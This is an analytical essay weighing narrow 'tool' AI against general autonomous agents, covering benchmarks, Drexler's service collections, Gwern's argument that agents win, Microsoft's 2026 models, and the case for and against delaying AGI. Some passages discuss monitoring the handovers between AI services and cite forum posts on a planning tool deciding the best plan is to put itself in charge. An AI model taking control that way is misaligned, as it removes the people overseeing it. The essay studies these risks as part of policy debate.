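In medicine, the answer depends on whether the task uses words or images. Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google trained further on medical questions, scored 86.5% on a set of questions like those in American licensing exams. In 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts and no extra medical training. Both systems began as general models, so these results compare specialised training with prompting and don't show how well a model trained only on medicine would do.

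Mammograms gave the opposite result. In 2025, researchers at Emory University tested GPT-5 on four public collections of mammograms. It did worse than both human experts and models trained for the task, with a sensitivity of about 64% and a specificity of about 52%. If it screened 1,000 women, 6 of whom had cancer, it would detect about 4 of the cancers and raise about 470 false alarms. The narrow program in the earlier example would detect 5 and raise 50 false alarms. Newer general models may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal to match software that hospitals already use.

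General models have a clearer advantage at suggesting hypotheses, which is hard to turn into a narrow task because nobody agrees how to score the answers. In February 2025, Google reported on its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that all ran on Gemini. Biologists at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and the co-scientist proposed their unpublished explanation within two days. This was useful work, though less than the first reports suggested. *New Scientist* later reported that a 2023 paper by the same team already contained an important part of the answer, and the lead biologist said that the pieces were all in print and the system had put them together.

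No narrow tool leads contests in forecasting world events, since a question about an election may depend on law, economics and the health of one politician. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared general language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

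Narrow systems therefore do best when the input is a particular kind of measurement, such as an X-ray or a map of air pressure, and there is a clear measure of error. General models do best when the task is in words and draws on many subjects. Some tasks that sound narrow need broad knowledge. In Aguirre's example, a fairly small system can drive well most of the time, but very high reliability requires a broad understanding of the world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road knows that a child may follow.

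This makes Aguirre's claim easier to defend than Yampolskiy's. Aguirre says that people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up only systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. His Tool AI includes general models that answer questions without acting, so it could sit the Olympiad or suggest a hypothesis. Yampolskiy would give up more, because he wants developers to stop improving general models and concentrate on narrow ones. Aguirre also suggests a compromise in which a developer splits its computing power evenly between general training and a few specialities. The resulting model might be superhuman at the specialities and about as good as a person at everything else, but it wouldn't have the safety that comes from knowing only one domain.

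### Drexler's combined services

Drexler proposes a different way around the limits of narrow systems, combining a great many of them. He thinks of general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. A single mind could have that ability, but so could a collection of services that includes services for building other services.

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a rare disease:

1. A search service collects what is known about the disease.
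2. Another service ranks the proteins that a drug might block, and a biologist picks one.
3. A third generates molecules, and a fourth predicts which are poisonous.
4. Nobody has a service that predicts whether these molecules will reach the lungs. A development service gathers data, trains a model for this and tests it.
5. Chemists make the best few molecules, and doctors decide whether to begin a trial.

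No single service does the whole job or needs a goal beyond its own step. The new model in step 4 shows how the collection could spread to tasks nobody planned for. Drexler expects such a collection to cover more and more tasks until it is almost comprehensive. By then, he argues, an agent that rewrites itself would be easier to build but would add little. He also thinks the services can be used to check each other. A laboratory could buy a second poison predictor from another company and look closely at every molecule for which their predictions differ.

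Drexler argues that a service can safely use extensive knowledge of the wider world. Knowing about cricket helps a translation program to translate a sports report, and its task is still only to translate. But a program with such knowledge lacks some of the safety of a network that has learned only about proteins.

Aguirre's version puts more weight on what passes between the parts. Some parts may be neural networks that nobody understands, but none would be close to AGI, and people could inspect everything passed from one part to another. In the drug example, the biologist can read the ranked list of proteins before it is used. AI systems might work faster if they exchanged long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, but Aguirre says human understanding should come first.

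The number of handovers can grow quickly. Six services in a row have 5 handovers, which a small team can monitor. If any service can send results to any other, six services have 15 possible connections and 100 services have 4,950. People would need software to monitor that many connections, and would have to trust that software.

A more serious objection is that the combination may itself be a general agent. Someone or something has to decide which service to use next, read the result and change the plan when a step fails. If a person does this, the system stays a tool but works at the person's pace. A developer who wants it to go faster can have a program do this in a loop. By Aguirre's tests, the whole system would then be general, capable and autonomous, even though every part had passed inspection as a narrow tool. The program would also need enough knowledge of proteins, poisons and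 trial rules to coordinate the services, and the obvious choice is a general language model. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, already uses one this way.

Drexler replies that large design projects divide naturally into smaller tasks that don't need an agent, and that human guidance adds value because people know what they want. But he also writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes one way such behaviour might arise. A person asks a planning tool for the best way to reach some goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

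Another post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, accepts the danger but doesn't treat it as an objection to tools in particular, because anyone who can build a safe general system can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one, whatever components it uses. Drexler has said that his picture of AI services assumes that concerns about agents are valid.

### Gwern's argument that agents win

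In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he later extended, Gwern doubts that people will stay content with tools. He makes an economic argument and a technical one.

The economic argument is that people want finished work. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, not just to have good directions. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. Suppose an insurance claim takes software 1 minute and a clerk 9 minutes. Making the software instant would cut the total time by 10%, while removing the clerk would cut it by 90%. As the software improves, the clerk accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the company has more reason to accept software that is slightly worse than the clerk but much faster.

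The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is chess played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, he says, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

The technical argument is that a system learns better if it can act, because it can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0°C and 1,000°C, at which a material starts to break down. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500°C and halve the range each time, locating the temperature to within a degree in 10 tests. A system limited to tests at random temperatures would need well over 1,000 for similar precision.

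Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He accepts that agents are harder to build and may need far more computing power to train.

Results since 2016 support much of the technical argument. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training a language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct solutions, raised its score on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. The same year, OpenAI released a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. GPT-4o got 0.6% right alone and 1.9% with a web browser. Deep Research, an agent trained to plan its own searches over many steps, got 51.5%. OpenAI wrote the test and had trained the agent on similar tasks, but the gap is very large.

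However, many of Gwern's examples involve harmless actions. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine, or which training example to study next, is not sending emails or moving money. DeepSeek's model learned by trial and error, but it only produced text. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of learning by acting and still release a system that only gives answers. The chemist, too, could let software choose the temperatures but set the oven by hand. Tools lose most of their advantage in research like the web searches, where the agent has to act outside the laboratory to find what it needs.

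Evidence on how AI is used partly supports the economic argument. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting with agents. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that businesses using Claude through its programming interface handed over whole tasks 77% of the time, though some of these tasks needed only one reply. Programmers have been impatient with supervision, and many Claude Code users switch off its permission checks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

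But people pay for finished work only if it is good enough. In October 2025, researchers from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Agents have improved since, so the figure is a poor guide to their current abilities, but it helps explain why many companies were still experimenting.

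Gwern himself says that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there". Medicine is one of those places. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software saved radiologists a lot of reading but left every decision to them. Narrow tools can also remain in use where there are no actions for an agent to take, as in weather forecasting.

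### What Microsoft has built since 2025

Suleyman's plan for humanist superintelligence is a useful test of whether a large company will stay with specialised systems. In October 2025, shortly before he published it, Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with new partners, as The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence* reports. He later told the *Financial Times* that he wanted "true AI self-sufficiency", which meant relying less on OpenAI's models.

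Microsoft then reorganised its AI division. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* reports that Suleyman moved to work on highly capable models, while another executive took over the user experience of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. The company gave mostly commercial reasons. It wanted better products, lower running costs and models that suited its business customers.

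Microsoft presented seven of its own models at its 2026 Build conference. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* describes five, and the other two are cheaper versions of the image and voice models.

| Model | Task | Is it narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning, mathematics, code and conversation | No |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Programming, as an agent | One field, but it acts |
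| MAI-Image-2.5 | Making and editing images | Yes |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turning speech in 43 languages into text | Yes |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Reading text aloud in 15 languages | Yes |

Most of the list is narrow, but the main product, MAI-Thinking-1, is not. Microsoft says it scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics contest and matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test, and that people preferred its answers to those of another Claude model across 1,350 blind comparisons. These claims come from Microsoft itself, which is competing to build the best general model.

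The company also made Microsoft Discovery generally available. TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build “humanist superintelligence”* describes it as a platform on which specialised agents form hypotheses and test them in a continuous loop. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, with agents instead of simple tools. At the same event, Suleyman said that within a few years developers would use a thousand times more computing power to train the leading models, and that he wanted AI to serve people, not replace them.

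Microsoft's superintelligence team builds frontier models and then tunes them for particular industries, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), an interview with the team's leader, Ali Farhadi. In October, Suleyman told staff about MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. He said it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a summary of a *Business Insider* report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft ran that comparison privately, so outsiders can't check it.

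MAI-Base-2 is a base model, a broad foundation on which developers build other products. Microsoft has therefore specialised its products but not the model underneath, and most of the safety advantages of a narrow task depend on what that model has learned. Suleyman, however, wrote only that his systems would "tend towards" single domains. His plan was firmer about restricting their autonomy, and he may still do that, but the coding model and Discovery both move towards more autonomy.

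### When waiting is better

Narrow tools don't have to replace general AI for ever. Aguirre wants people to use tools while they work out how to build more powerful systems safely. He argues that waiting has a large advantage because the benefits of AGI will still be available later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. In its simplest form, the argument is that waiting is better when

fall in the probability of catastrophe × what is at stake > years of delay × benefit lost each year

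Suppose that 1,000 units of value are at stake, each year of delay loses 1 unit, and 20 years of work would cut the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. Waiting 20 years saves 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 units in expectation and loses 20, so it is better to wait. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, and modest changes reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Value of the lower risk | Cost of delay | Better choice |
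|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | Wait |
| Risk falls only to 4% | 10 | 20 | Go ahead |
| The work takes 50 years | 40 | 50 | Go ahead |
| Tools supply 80% of the lost benefit | 40 | 4 | Wait |
| Tools supply 80%, and risk falls only to 4% | 10 | 4 | Wait |

The last two rows show why it matters so much to this argument how well tools perform. If tools can do most of what general AI would do, little is lost by waiting, and even a small gain in safety justifies it.

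Rivals are a bigger difficulty. Suppose a careful developer waits and a careless one builds the system at once, with an 8% risk of catastrophe. The world gets the benefits without delay, but the risk is 3 percentage points higher than if the careful developer had gone ahead, a loss of 30 units. If everyone waits, the world gains 40 − 20 = 20 units. The expected gain and loss from waiting are equal when the chance of a careless rival is 40% (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30), so the careful developer should wait only if the chance is lower than that. Aguirre proposes binding everyone to the same rules, so that no company has to wait alone.

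### The case against delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that supporters of waiting tend to overlook the people who will die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 1.2 billion would die in 20 years, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing might have saved many of them. He compares building it to a risky operation for a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

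In his simplest model, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with it they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, *x* would have to be below 33%.

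Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls over time as researchers make progress on safety. His formula for the delay that maximizes average lifespan gives these results.

| Risk at the start | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

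If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year. Waiting is pointless if the risk falls very slowly and soon becomes unnecessary if it falls very quickly, so long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

A fall from 5% to 1% over 20 years, as in the earlier example, is a decline of about 8% a year, and at that rate Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of zero. The results differ because the example assumed a much smaller loss from delay. It assumed that each year's delay loses 1 unit in 1,000, whereas in Bostrom's model a year loses about 24 in 1,000, since 2.5% of people die each year and each of them misses more than a thousand years of life. His model somewhat overstates this loss. A constant death rate of 2.5% would kill about 39% of people within 20 years, whereas 170,000 deaths a day would kill closer to 15%. Even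 15% is well above the 4% whom the lower risk would save.

Bostrom also considers people who value the near future more, or who wouldn't risk a normal lifespan for a chance at a very long one. Both preferences favor longer delays, but seldom very long ones. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Aguirre's plan is almost the reverse, because it stops before anyone builds such a system.

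One of Bostrom's points supports the case for tools. If medicine improved without AGI, people could wait longer for AGI without more of them dying. If it became clear that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might bring this about but doubts that it will happen soon, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients around the world. Rentosertib, the lung fibrosis drug that AI helped to design, has to go through the same slow process.

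Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but including them could change the answer completely. If doing so raised the stakes in the illustrative example from 1,000 units to 100,000, it would be worth waiting 20 years to cut the risk by just 0.02 percentage points. A defender of Bostrom could reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who won't be born for centuries.

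Haggstrom also objects that nobody has asked the public. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to acting on Bostrom's numbers, because a patient chooses whether to have a risky operation, while a few companies would choose for everyone whether to take the risk from AI. Those companies may also accept more risk than the public would. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept more.

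### Keeping developers to narrow tools

Many users prefer agents and rival companies want to sell them, so good intentions are unlikely to keep developers to narrow tools. Aguirre's limits on computing power would not affect most narrow systems. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would put AlphaFold's at about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or one five-millionth of his cap. He thinks a cap would also make combined systems more attractive. They take more engineering than one enormous network, but developers who can't build such a network have a reason to do the extra work.

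But a cap on computing power doesn't distinguish narrow AI from general AI, and it weakens over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer working under the same cap three years later could build a model that would originally have needed more than 20 times as much computing power. MAI-Base-2 is an example, if Suleyman is right that it needed only a quarter of its rival's computing power. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may need to get tighter.

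Liability would give companies a reason to choose narrow products. Suppose a general agent would earn a company $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, while a narrow tool would earn $70 million with almost no risk. If victims had to prove fault and succeeded one time in five, the company would expect to pay $10 million in damages, and the agent would still be more profitable. If the company were liable regardless of fault, it would expect to pay $50 million, and the tool would be more profitable. But a company worth only $1 billion can't pay $5 billion. Its expected loss would be only $10 million, so it would choose the agent unless the law also made it buy insurance. Aguirre agrees that liability isn't the right way to prevent very large risks to the public, and relies on licences for those.

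Licences would let a regulator refuse a dangerous system before anyone is hurt. Bostrom thinks that licensing might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. Companies might complete the paperwork without becoming any safer. A regulator would also have to decide whether a coding agent or a collection of services counts as general, and developers would have a strong incentive to say that theirs did not.

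Public money could make narrow tools better without forbidding anything. AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements that scientists, many of them publicly funded, had made freely available. Governments could pay for similar collections in fields that lack them, and could run contests like CASP to measure progress. They could also pay hospitals to test tools on their own patients. These measures would not stop a company from building AGI, but they would be worth taking even if the other policies failed, and they would reduce what people lose by waiting for it.

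Critics also worry about what enforcement could lead to. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong:

- It may come too early, so that people think it pointless and refuse another when they need it.
- Work may move to secret projects or to less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security may shift work from companies to armies.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ends.
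- Governments may build a system of surveillance that outlasts its purpose.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum essay, applies the fourth worry to tools themselves. Language models that plan well are useful while people stay in charge, but once somebody built an agent, they would make it far more powerful. The essay suggests it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first serious agents are weak. That would mean accepting the harm weak agents do, some of which has already happened, in the hope of learning from it.

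The danger of surveillance depends on what governments have to watch. Aguirre's plan focuses on the makers of advanced chips and the owners of very large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. The plan would become much more intrusive if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, so a cap is more practical for 10 years than for 50. Bostrom sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.
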